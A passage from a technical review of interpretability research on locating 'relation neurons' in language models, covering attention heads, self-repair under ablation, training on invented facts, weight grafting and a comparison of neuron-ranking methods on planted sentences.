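The last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. In "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is", that token is "is", which carries almost no information about language. The words "mother tongue" come before the subject, and restoring a single output there had almost no effect. The high scores therefore probably reflect where the model assembles its answer. The effect is also tiny in Llama 2, the model in which the other group searched for relation neurons.

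Liu, Liu and colleagues converted the last token's vector after each layer into a ranking of the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on a list of 200 typical answers for the relation, such as countries for "citizen of". In GPT-2 XL, this share rose until layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Blocking the MLP updates at the last token reduced the share much more than blocking the attention updates. That supports the search for relation neurons in MLP blocks, at least for the step that turns a relation into candidate answers. But a list of countries fits "citizen of", "born in" and many other relations, so the neurons behind the rise could represent a type of answer rather than a specific relation.

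They then built an editor, RETS, that changes an MLP layer at the last relation token. An added constraint keeps the outputs for other subjects close to their original values. The next table compares it with ROME on 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. The last two columns give the percentage of tests in which the original answer stayed more likely than the new one.

| Editor | New answer preferred after rewording | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
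|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

An edit at the subject also changes the model's predictions for the subject's other relations, and an unconstrained edit at the relation token also changes its predictions for other subjects. The second effect suggests that the inputs to the MLP in layer 36 are similar for different subjects with the same relation, as they should be if relation neurons exist there. However, the edit changes a whole weight matrix, so the similarity could be spread over thousands of neurons. RETS edits are more precise than ROME's, but they survive rewording less often.

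### Attention heads as carriers of relations

Popovič and Färber compared attention heads and MLP neurons in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They took natural sentences, such as one about an actor's wife and her son, and had four models fill in the blanked-out names. Just before a model produced the second name, they recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream. They selected 3,000 features per relation by average precision, the score used in the Llama 2 search, and trained a linear probe on them to identify the relation.

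In the main test, the probe saw five examples of each of five relations and then classified new sentences. Random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy.

| Features | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, each head separately | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 89.7 |
| Attention, heads not separated | 83.7 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| MLP neurons | 85.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 80.4 |
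| MLP neurons, split by the head that supplied the input | 90.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |

Single heads beat ordinary MLP neurons by 4 to 10 points, but almost all of the advantage disappeared when each neuron's activation was split into the parts that come from each head. Separating the heads therefore seems to matter more than the choice between attention and MLP. With ten relations instead of five, the split MLP features beat the head features in all four models.

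The separate heads did much worse with only one example per relation, at 38 to 43 per cent, while unseparated attention scored 59 to 66 per cent. Chance may explain part of this, because with five examples in total, one feature in five will have its highest value on the right example by luck. In the 8B model, that would be about 840,000 of the 4.2 million head features, and the search has to pick 3,000.

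The probe's accuracy varied greatly between relations when it had to choose among 16. The F1 score combines the share of the probe's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 99 per cent for "constellation" but only 40 per cent for "part of", 41 for "spouse", 47 for "mother" and 48 for "child". Popovič and Färber found that the probe did worse on relations with many possible answers and on those whose pairs of entities are usually linked by more than one relation. A mother and her son, for example, are linked by both "mother" and "child". The pattern resembles the Llama 2 results, where star_constellation depended on few neurons and the two parent relations shared most of theirs.

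These scores measure how well an observer can read the relation, which the prompt already expresses. Popovič and Färber didn't remove the selected features to see whether the model relied on them, and a similar test in Llama 2 had given inconsistent results. So attention heads carry readable relational information, but the evidence that relation-specific parts of them drive recall is weaker.

An ablation study of a different behaviour suggests why a relation-specific search can mislead. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a model becomes more likely to give "Tokyo" as the capital of China. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of 19 relations to find heads whose removal reduces this copying. A recovery score of 1 means that removing the heads cancelled the distracting sentence's whole effect.

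Zheng and Shi's sets of 80 heads, each found for one relation, had an average recovery of 1.40 on that relation. A set found on a mixture of relations reached 1.46, while heads that rarely turned up in the separate searches reached 0.08. Most of the effect of a "relation-specific" set therefore came from heads that many relations share. Some specificity remained, since a set found on one relation worked better there than sets found on others. The study tested copying from the prompt, not recalling facts, but a search for relation neurons could also mistake shared neurons for relation-specific ones.

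### Self-repair

An ablation score is a *total effect*, which includes every later component's response to the ablation. The *direct effect* is what the component itself adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. Removing an important component should also disrupt the components that depend on it, which would make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

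In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's preferred token, also pushed it down less.

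Together, these two responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits at the middle layers. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

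Self-repair also occurs for single attention heads, but less predictably. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, and also in other models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied widely from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

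Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that involves no backup component at all. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left grows:

new logit = (S ÷ S′) × (old logit − direct effect)

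If the old logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79. The 2 per cent change in scale reduces the drop from 0.5 to 0.21. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 every time under zero ablation and 91 per cent of the time under resampling, so the repair also depends on the replacement value.

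Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to a small set of MLP neurons, varying from prompt to prompt, that normally cancel the output of earlier components. McGrath and colleagues warn that such neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. Researchers who assume that each influential neuron represents a company or a relation would misdescribe them.

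### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that in "self-repair" the later component is always responding, by a fixed amount for each unit of change in its input. The name suggests a backup that activates only after a failure. Deleting a component tests only one size of change, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

Gradients can help. Suppose a component directly adds 10 to the answer's logit. A *counterweight* always subtracts 0.7 for each unit the component adds. A *backup* does nothing while the component is near its normal value and adds 7 once the component is removed.

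| Later component | Direct effect | Gradient times activation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With a counterweight, the gradient and ablation scores agree, and 3 is the component's net contribution in the intact model. A backup could make the gradient and ablation rankings disagree, because the gradient doesn't capture a response that begins only after a large change, though other kinds of curvature can produce the same gap.

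*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for counterweights between neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one wrote, even without intervention. The MLP blocks do most of the reversing. When the researchers scaled a layer's contribution from zero to twice its size, the strength of the reversal changed almost linearly. At zero, the next layer began to add what was missing, most strongly in the earlier layers, though the researchers caution that this effect may have a separate cause. They did not find this reversal in GPT-2 or Phi, so the balance between counterweights and backups may differ between models.

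### What this does to an ablation ranking

Self-repair changes the order of ablation scores because it restores a larger share of some components' effects than others. If every component lost 70 per cent of its effect to repair, the scores would shrink but keep their order. For example, if a middle-layer neuron has a direct effect of 1.0 and later components restore 70 per cent of it, its ablation score is 0.3. A last-layer neuron with a direct effect of 0.5 and no repair scores 0.5, so it ranks higher despite having half the direct effect.

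This repair could matter for relation neurons, because most of those selected in Llama 2 were in the middle layers, which is also where repair was strongest in Chinchilla. But these measurements come from whole layers and single heads. Removing one MLP neuron is a much smaller change. It might be too small to activate a backup component, but a component that offsets the output of others would still respond in proportion.

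Ablating components in groups helps when the researcher already knows part of the group. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads contribute most to a task about choosing the right name, and eight known backups can take over from them. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other heads by ablating each one alone, a backup ranked above a non-backup with probability 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a random ranking. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were ablated raised this probability to 0.94. The same approach should reveal redundant pairs like neurons 4 and 5 in the five-neuron model, as long as the researcher has already identified one member.

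A group ablation can still miss backups outside the group, and its result depends on how much compensation remains available. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. As the removals went on, the backups contributed more, and other heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost no suppression left to reduce. Removing the next head could then do more damage than removing the same head at the start, so a head's score depends on the order of removal.

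Limited compensation may also explain why most of the Llama 2 failures that appeared between 1,000 and 3,000 removals required both the first 1,000 neurons and the additional 2,000 to be off. Later components may be able to compensate for losing the additional 2,000 alone, but not for losing all 3,000. To test this, an experimenter could switch off only the additional 2,000 again, with all later components frozen at their original values. If most of the answers then failed, later components must have been compensating for the loss.

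## Training on invented relations

The searches for relation neurons described so far used facts that models had learned from ordinary text, whose contents the researchers could not control. Liu and colleagues, for example, could only estimate how often each fact appeared in Llama 2's training data.

Researchers can gain that control by inventing facts and training a model on them. The facts can't have been in the model's earlier training data, so a copy saved before this training serves as a baseline. If a neuron already separates CEO prompts from headquarters prompts in that copy, it didn't learn to do so from the new facts. Researchers also decide how often each fact appears, which subjects the relations share and how many answers are possible. To find out whether frequent facts survive ablation better, for example, they could train the model on half the facts ten times as often as on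 the others.

### A design for testing relation neurons

An experiment on company_ceo could go as follows:

1. Invent 300 companies and 300 people, and check that the model can't answer questions about them.
2. Give each company a chief executive, a founder and a home city at random, so that each person runs one company and founded another.
3. Write several sentence templates for each relation, including some without the obvious word, such as "Ilse Marrow runs Brelvane". Keep at least one template per relation out of training.
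4. Split the companies into three groups of 100 that have no people or cities in common. Train the model on groups A and B, and leave out group C.
5. Save the model before training, at several points during it and at the end. Rank the neurons in each saved copy using group A.
6. Switch off the top neurons and test the model on group B, using the templates kept out of training.

The founder relation is the most useful comparison because it has the same subjects and type of answer as company_ceo. A neuron that responds to companies, or that makes any person's name more likely, should matter equally for both. Only a neuron with some connection to "CEO of" should matter more for company_ceo.

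Held-out entities need more care here than in a search on real facts. If a company is absent from training, the model has no fact about it for an ablation to remove. Group B therefore has to be in the training data but not in the search. Group C contains companies absent from training. If a neuron fires on "The CEO of" followed by one of these companies, it must be responding to the relation or the wording rather than to a stored fact.

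A pretrained model already has some representation of what a chief executive is, and it may reuse existing neurons for invented companies. The experiment would then show how the model attaches new facts to a relation it already knows. To watch a model learn a relation from the beginning, researchers would also have to invent the relation, such as a new kind of partnership between companies.

No published study appears to have trained a model on invented relations and then ranked the same neurons by gradient, activation and ablation. Each of the studies below covers part of this design.

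### Scores that only training gives

Training on known facts makes it possible to record how each neuron's weights changed. Let θᵢ be the list of all the weights of neuron i, which has 12,288 entries for a hidden unit in Llama-2-7B. Let gᵢ(t) be the gradient of the training error with respect to those weights at step t, and let η(t) be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Two natural scores are

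accumulated gradient = Σ η(t) · ‖gᵢ(t)‖

weight change = ‖θᵢ(end) − θᵢ(start)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Both concern the neuron's weights during training, unlike the gradient rankings in earlier sections, which concern its activation in a finished model.

In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts η(t) · gᵢ(t) from the weights. The total change is then

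θᵢ(end) − θᵢ(start) = −Σ η(t) · gᵢ(t)

so the weight change can't exceed the accumulated gradient, and it is smaller when steps cancel. For example, if a weight has a gradient of 1 at one step and −1 at the next, with a learning rate of 0.1, its accumulated gradient is 0.2 and its weight change is zero. A neuron that learned something early and lost it later could therefore rank high on one list and low on the other.

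Most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer or a variant of it, which weakens the link between the two scores. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If one weight has a constant gradient of 1 and another has a constant gradient of 0.001, Adam moves both by about the same amount, although their accumulated gradients differ by a factor of 1,000.

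Neither score is specific to a relation. Suppose the model trains once on 1,500 sentences, covering 100 companies with three relations per company and five templates per relation, and that each sentence adds 1 to the accumulated gradient of every neuron that responds to it.

| What the neuron responds to | All sentences | CEO sentences | Average of the other two relations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
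| Any sentence | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| One company | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One person's name | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The word "CEO", in three of the five templates | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| The relation company_ceo | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The neuron that responds to any sentence has the highest total, though it is not specific to company_ceo. Subtracting the average for the other relations removes it, along with the neuron for one company. The neuron for the word "CEO" remains, and only the varied templates distinguish it from the relation neuron. If all five templates contained "CEO", the two neurons would have the same score.

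Real gradients also shrink as the model learns. It may learn the templates after a few hundred sentences, because they repeat so often, but take much longer to learn which person goes with which company. Early gradients would then be largest for neurons that handle the wording, and later gradients for neurons that handle particular companies and people. A relation neuron that already worked before training might change very little and come near the bottom of both rankings.

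### An early experiment on words

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* reports an early attempt to find neurons through their training history. The researchers trained three-layer language models with 12.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They recorded the weight change each training example caused at every step, which took about 882 gigabytes of storage for one run. They then kept the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them.

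One neuron's weights changed sharply when the training text contained "war". As a check, the researchers set the neuron to zero and looked at the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the ablation. The prediction changed in 130 of them, usually to "war", so the neuron had mostly been suppressing that word.

The neuron wasn't among the ten most active or ten least active neurons on "war", so a search by average activation would not have found it. The experiment compared training changes, ablation and activation, but for words instead of relations. The "war" neuron appears to be an output of the block's second weight matrix, which would make it a coordinate of the block's output rather than a hidden unit.

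The method was less successful elsewhere. For a neuron linked to "season", ablation changed only 18 of 130 predictions. In the first layer, zeroing one neuron changed predictions involving 330 different words, but the training record had identified only eight of them. Large weight changes could therefore help locate a neuron that affected predictions without describing its effect well.

### Ten thousand invented people

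Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, used a much larger set of invented facts about 10,000 people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type. Each person had one six-sentence biography that gave these facts in that order, and each sentence had 21 to 33 possible templates. Each relation had one fixed question, such as "What is the job of Meghan Charles?"

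The training data included all 10,000 biographies, but questions about only 5,000 of the people. Questions about the other 5,000 people tested whether the model could answer a question about a fact it had seen only as a statement. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of *fine-tuning*, which means training a pretrained model further on new data. Two-stage training used the biographies first and the questions afterwards, while mixed training shuffled them together.

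In March 2026 Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues presented a shorter version of the work at a Japanese conference on language processing that doesn't use peer review. The shorter version gives these results for Llama 3.2 3B, as percentages of exact answers.

| Training | Completing biographies | Questions, people with questions in training | Questions, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
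| Biographies only | 98.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Biographies, then questions | 97.2 | 100.0 | 35.9 |
| Mixed | 97.4 | 98.4 | 74.7 |

The row for the untrained model confirms that it didn't know the facts. In the other rows, accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. After training on biographies alone, the model could complete almost all of them but could answer almost no questions. A researcher who searched using only questions could conclude that the model had no neurons for these relations, even though it had stored the facts.

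The accuracy of the two fine-tuned models on the last group of questions also varied between relations.

| | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 67,200 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 263 | 8 |
| Two-stage training | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 |
| Mixed training | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 |

In the two-stage model, accuracy fell steadily from the first sentence of the biography to the fifth. The number of possible answers can't explain this, since birth dates had by far the most. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the text before each fact. In training, a person's job came after their name, birth date, birth city and university, but a question contains only the name and the relation.

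They tested this by training a simple classifier to predict the start of the job title from the model's internal state. In the two-stage model, the classifier's accuracy differed considerably between full biographies and questions. When they replaced the biography with a single sentence about the job, the gap shrank to less than 10 points, so the missing context mattered more than the switch from statement to question.

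The fixed sentence order makes it hard to use these data to find relation neurons. The job was always in the fourth sentence, right after the university, so a neuron that responds to the fourth sentence, or to a preceding university name, would look exactly like a neuron for jobs. Shuffling the sentences would remove this problem. The answers also repeat, with about 100 people for each job and 1,250 for each blood type, so neurons for particular answers could still work on held-out people.

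In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues then searched for the weights behind successful recall. For each weight, they added up the learning rate times the gradient, separately for biographies and for questions. They kept the 100 million highest-scoring weights in each case and called the weights on both lists *shared parameters*. To save computing time, they estimated the scores from only 20 of the 10,000 people.

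They then looked for a small set of fine-tuned weights that would restore most of the model's performance with all the others at their original values. In the mixed Llama model, this took 5.08 million weights, of which 0.47 million were shared parameters. When they reset the shared parameters to their original values and repeated the search without them, accuracy was 58.2 points lower. The two-stage model had 0.38 million shared parameters, and the gap was 27.6 points.

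This is good evidence that the shared parameters matter for recall, because the search could not find full replacements for them. However, the paper doesn't compare them with another set of weights of the same size, so the gap could partly reflect the loss of nearly half a million heavily trained weights, whichever lists they came from.

The scores also pool all six relations. A weight could rank high on both lists because it helps to process names or to produce the answer "landscape architect". Looking for relation neurons would require a separate score for each relation, summed over each neuron's weights. The formula also keeps the signs of the gradients. As written, it ranks a weight last if training pushes it steadily upwards, since a weight rises when its gradient is negative.

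Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients from a biography and a question about the same fact with respect to the model's internal state in a late layer. For facts that the mixed model recalled correctly, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction throughout training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1.0. In two-stage training, the similarity stayed below 0.7. They measured it only in directions selected partly for separating successful recall from failed recall, so some of the contrast came from that selection. The result still suggests a practical test for a relation neuron, which is whether its gradients agree across wordings as well as across companies.

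### Swapping weights between two models

Zhang and colleagues reset weights for the whole prompt. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) instead changed them at selected tokens to find out whether a fine-tuned model retrieves a new fact when it reads the subject's name or only just before it answers.

Activation patching is poorly suited to this question, they argue, because replacing the residual stream at some point also deletes everything that earlier layers wrote there. Their method, *dynamic weight grafting*, leaves the residual stream in place and changes the weights that process it. Each component c, such as one layer's feed-forward block, has a switch γ for every token t:

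weights of c at t = fine-tuned weights if γ(c, t) = 1, original weights if γ(c, t) = 0

If the model gives the new answer with only a few switches on, those components and tokens are enough to retrieve the fact.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on facts about which actors starred in a film together. One dataset had invented films with real actors, another had invented films with invented actors, and a third had real films with their actors shuffled. Each contained 1,000 sets of film details, written out in five article templates and five question templates. All three datasets gave similar results, and the numbers below come from the one with invented films and real actors.

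Each test prompt gave one actor's name, and the model had to name the co-star. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely. Nief and colleagues chose this lenient standard because an uncertain model might start with "the" or the film's title, or split "Robert" into different tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. Either place alone was sometimes enough:

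- On the *enrichment* route, the model adds the new information while it reads the actor's name, and the original weights can extract it later. This route alone reached 28 per cent in GPT-2 XL.
- On the *recall* route, the model retrieves the information at the last token, even if the original weights processed the name. This route alone reached 53 per cent in Gemma, compared with 100 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model.

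A fact can therefore have two partly redundant routes, at different tokens and often in different layers. Liu and colleagues' search averages each neuron's activation over the prompt, so it can't show which route a neuron belongs to. Ablating only one route may also do little damage if the other still works, as with neurons 4 and 5 in the five-neuron model.

To find out which components the recall route uses, Nief and colleagues needed a control model that had learned the task but not the answers. A language model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't produce Herzog when given Cage. They used this known weakness to build the control, training it on each pair of actors in only one order. They trained a second model on both orders, then transferred weights from it to the control at the last token.

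In Gemma and Llama 3, transferring the feed-forward blocks and only the attention output matrix, which writes the heads' results to the residual stream, nearly matched transferring the feed-forward blocks and all of attention. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. Leaving out the output matrix reduced accuracy by 29 per cent in Gemma and 41 per cent in Llama 3, so a search restricted to feed-forward neurons would miss some of the components involved in recall here too.

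In another experiment, Nief and colleagues took the attention weights for the first actor's name and the last token from a control model trained on similar sentences about different actors and films. Only the output matrices and feed-forward blocks at the last token, in the second half of the layers, came from a model trained on the tested facts. Accuracy reached 63 per cent in Gemma and 34 per cent in Llama 3.

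They call the model that had seen the tested facts "relation-specific", but it differs from the control model mainly in which actors it connects. Both models had learned what it means to star in a film with someone. A neuron that handles this relation for every pair of actors should therefore be present in both, and transferring weights between them would not reveal it. The late feed-forward blocks are better candidates for storing the particular pairs. The later conference version, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, fits this reading better because its full title refers to factual knowledge instead of relations.

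To look for the relation itself, an experimenter could transfer weights from the control model to the original pretrained model and see which ones help it handle new co-star prompts correctly. This would also pick up weights that help with the templates. Another control model, trained on a different relation with the same actors and similar sentences, would help separate the relation from the templates.

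The same technique could work for single neurons, though Nief and colleagues didn't try it. An experimenter could take the fine-tuned model, reset one neuron's weights to their values from before fine-tuning, and measure how much the answer's score drops. This would remove only what fine-tuning added to the neuron, whereas zero ablation also removes what the neuron did before.

Nief and colleagues also caution that mixing weights from two models can make the combined model's predictions less certain, so that it defaults to common words. When they trained the models more gently and mixed in ordinary text, each route alone became less accurate. The figures of 28 and 53 per cent may therefore partly reflect how hard they trained the models on a narrow set of sentences.

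### Locations that move during training

A ranking describes a model at one moment, and further training can change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks and repeatedly identifying the *circuit* for each task, the set of connected components that contributes most to the model's performance on that task. Their components were whole weight matrices, such as the one that computes the inputs to a layer's MLP neurons.

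They measured circuit distance, which adds up how much each connection's effect has changed since the start of training. They also measured circuit stability, the Spearman correlation between the rankings of connections found with two different samples of the task's examples. The table gives results for two tasks that depend mainly on attention, then for two factual tasks.

| Task | Circuit distance, attention | Circuit distance, MLP | Circuit stability, MLP |
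|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (factual questions) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵. The MLP parts of the factual circuits moved least. This suggests that locations found for relational facts before fine-tuning may remain useful for longer than those found for other tasks.

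The roles of single neurons could still change much more than the table suggests. In Mistral-7B, each MLP matrix holds weights for 14,336 hidden units. If two units in the same layer exchanged roles during training, the matrix would be just as important as before, and the circuit distance would be zero. But a list of relation neurons made before training would then contain the wrong unit. Measuring such changes would require ranking single neurons before and after training.

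Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing the circuit helps in choosing which components to train. They compared training only the 800 components they had located beforehand with training 800 random ones. On arithmetic, the located components had no substantial advantage. The difference was also small when they tried to make the model forget biological knowledge, a task that depends more on MLP blocks. The forgetting score was 0.736 for the located components, 0.716 for random components and 0.685 when they trained the whole model.

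When they instead used the circuit from a model that had already finished training, the selected components did substantially better on arithmetic. This supports their view that the original locations had gone out of date, but it isn't a practical shortcut because it requires training the model twice. In another comparison of methods, components chosen by gradients did markedly better on circuit distance. They take this as a sign that current gradients may help predict where a circuit will move.

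An experiment with invented relations could test that prediction on single neurons. The researchers would rank the neurons by activation, gradient and ablation before training, then check which ranking best predicts the neurons that matter for company_ceo after training. They should also train the model on the same sentences with the chief executives reassigned at random at each mention. The model could still learn the templates and names from those sentences, but not who leads which company, so any neurons that gain importance in both runs probably don't depend on the facts.

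## Planted facts: testing rankings against a known answer

Researchers who train a model on invented facts know what it has learned, but not where it stored those facts. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) controlled the location by training new sentences into small random sets of neurons. They counted how many of those neurons each of five ranking methods found, including an ablation score, a gradient score and an activation score. They then tried the same methods on passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training. They describe their work as the first systematic comparison of such methods on large language models.

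### Planting a sentence

The injection test, INJ, uses 156 sentences that define things which became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data are older than that, so the sentences are new to them. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model and did the following:

1. They picked 1 per cent of the MLP neurons at random from all layers. In a second version of the test they picked 0.1 per cent.
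2. They trained only the output vectors vᵢ of those neurons, on that one sentence, until the model gave each token a probability of about 95 per cent.
3. They ranked all the neurons with each method and selected the top k per cent in every layer.

The result is the *recall*, the share of the planted neurons that the method selected. Selecting 1 per cent of the neurons at random gives a recall of 1 per cent.

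Even a perfect ranking can't always reach 100 per cent. In the smallest GPT-2, the random draw picks 0.1 per cent of the neurons, about 37, and puts more than three in some layers and fewer in others. The selection takes three from each of the 12 layers, so a perfect ranking would find about 78 per cent of the drawn neurons on average.

### Five ways to rank the neurons

*Zero-Out* is zero ablation, one neuron at a time. The score is the rise in the model's prediction error on the text.

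Here, *integrated gradients* scales all of a layer's activations up from zero together, as the open-source *knowledge neurons* code does, and uses the next token's probability as the output. Chang and colleagues used 20 steps and found that using up to 300 did not improve the results.

The *Activations* score is the average over the tokens of |aᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. It doesn't depend on the activation's sign and, like Dai and colleagues' activation ranking, doesn't subtract the neuron's usual activity on other text.

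The other two methods come from research on shrinking networks, and both learn a *mask*. *Slimming* multiplies each activation by a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, which starts at 1. It freezes the model's weights and trains the masks to minimize

prediction error on the text + λ · Σ mᵢ

The penalty λ pushes every mask towards zero, so a mask stays well above zero only if its neuron helps enough with the text. The final value of mᵢ is neuron i's score.

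Suppose slimming trains the masks of the five-neuron model to maximize y − 0.6 · Σ mᵢ. Neuron 1 adds 2 to y, which exceeds its penalty of 0.6, so its mask stays at 1. Neuron 2 adds only 0.5 and neuron 3 adds nothing, so both masks fall to zero. The masks of the redundant neurons 4 and 5 can shrink to 0.5 each before y starts to drop, and they settle there. Slimming therefore ranks the pair just behind neuron 1, whereas zero-ablating them one at a time gave both a score of zero.

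Masks like 0.5 are awkward, because a researcher will later either keep a neuron or drop it. *Hard Concrete* encourages masks close to 0 or 1 by making them random during training:

sᵢ = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log mᵢ) / β)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the values split, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The method stretches sᵢ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many masks are exactly 0 or 1. The penalty is the expected number of masks above zero, and the final score is σ(log mᵢ). For neurons 4 and 5, this penalty favours keeping one and closing the other, so Hard Concrete could miss one neuron of a redundant pair.

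The masks also take little computing time. For one passage in Pythia 6.9B on a single graphics card, Activations took about 0.3 seconds, Slimming 12 seconds, Hard Concrete a minute, integrated gradients 43 minutes and Zero-Out 8.5 hours. Zero-Out would have needed about 177 days for 500 passages, and Chang and colleagues left it out for that model.

### How many planted neurons each method found

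The table gives recall in per cent. The number before the slash is for 1 per cent planted and 1 per cent selected, and the number after it is for 0.1 per cent planted and 0.1 per cent selected.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 / 56.4 | 29.7 / 47.5 | 34.3 / 48.5 | 36.8 / 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 / 58.9 | 19.3 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 48.3 | 39.9 / 48.5 |
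| Zero-Out | 24.9 / 54.1 | 4.1 / 14.3 | 10.6 / 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 / 53.5 | 4.3 / 13.8 | 11.6 / 18.0 | 12.8 / 29.3 |
| Activations | 3.0 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 21.6 | 7.9 / 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 |

The masks did best in every column, and the gap was large in the three bigger models. Zero-Out and integrated gradients had similar recall throughout, even though they are calculated differently.

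The Activations method came last in both GPT-2 models. But in the Pythia models with 0.1 per cent of neurons planted, it beat integrated gradients, and in Pythia 2.8B it also beat Zero-Out. When each method selected 0.5 per cent of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, Activations found 59.5 per cent of the planted ones and integrated gradients found 39.6 per cent.

I doubt that firing strength explains this.

 

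The training changed only the output vectors, so it could affect a planted neuron's activation only indirectly, through earlier layers. It can raise the neuron's score more directly by making the output vector longer, which increases the factor ‖vᵢ‖. When a tenth as many neurons hold the sentence, each vector probably has to change more, which would fit the rise in recall from 7.9 to 34.0 per cent in Pythia 6.9B. If so, Activations does well on this test partly because it detects unusually long vectors, and a ranking by plain activation would do worse.

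The gradient and ablation scores differed more when Chang and colleagues ranked all layers together than when they selected a fixed share from each layer. The next table shows recall with 0.1 per cent planted and selected.

| Method | GPT-2, within layers → all together | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Out | 54.1 → 57.4 | 14.3 → 14.7 | 16.5 → 16.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 → 36.0 | 13.8 → 2.5 | 18.0 → 12.6 |
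| Activations | 11.1 → 9.0 | 7.5 → 3.5 | 21.6 → 8.0 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the lower recall to a tendency of all the methods to score the bottom layers highest. This hardly hurt Zero-Out but greatly reduced the recall of integrated gradients. The reason may be completeness, the property that the integrated-gradients scores within a layer add up to the probability lost when the whole layer is set to zero. A layer that the model needs for all text therefore gets a high total whether or not it holds the planted sentence. Dai and colleagues applied one threshold to all of BERT's layers, so their search could have had the same problem.

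### Deleting memorized passages

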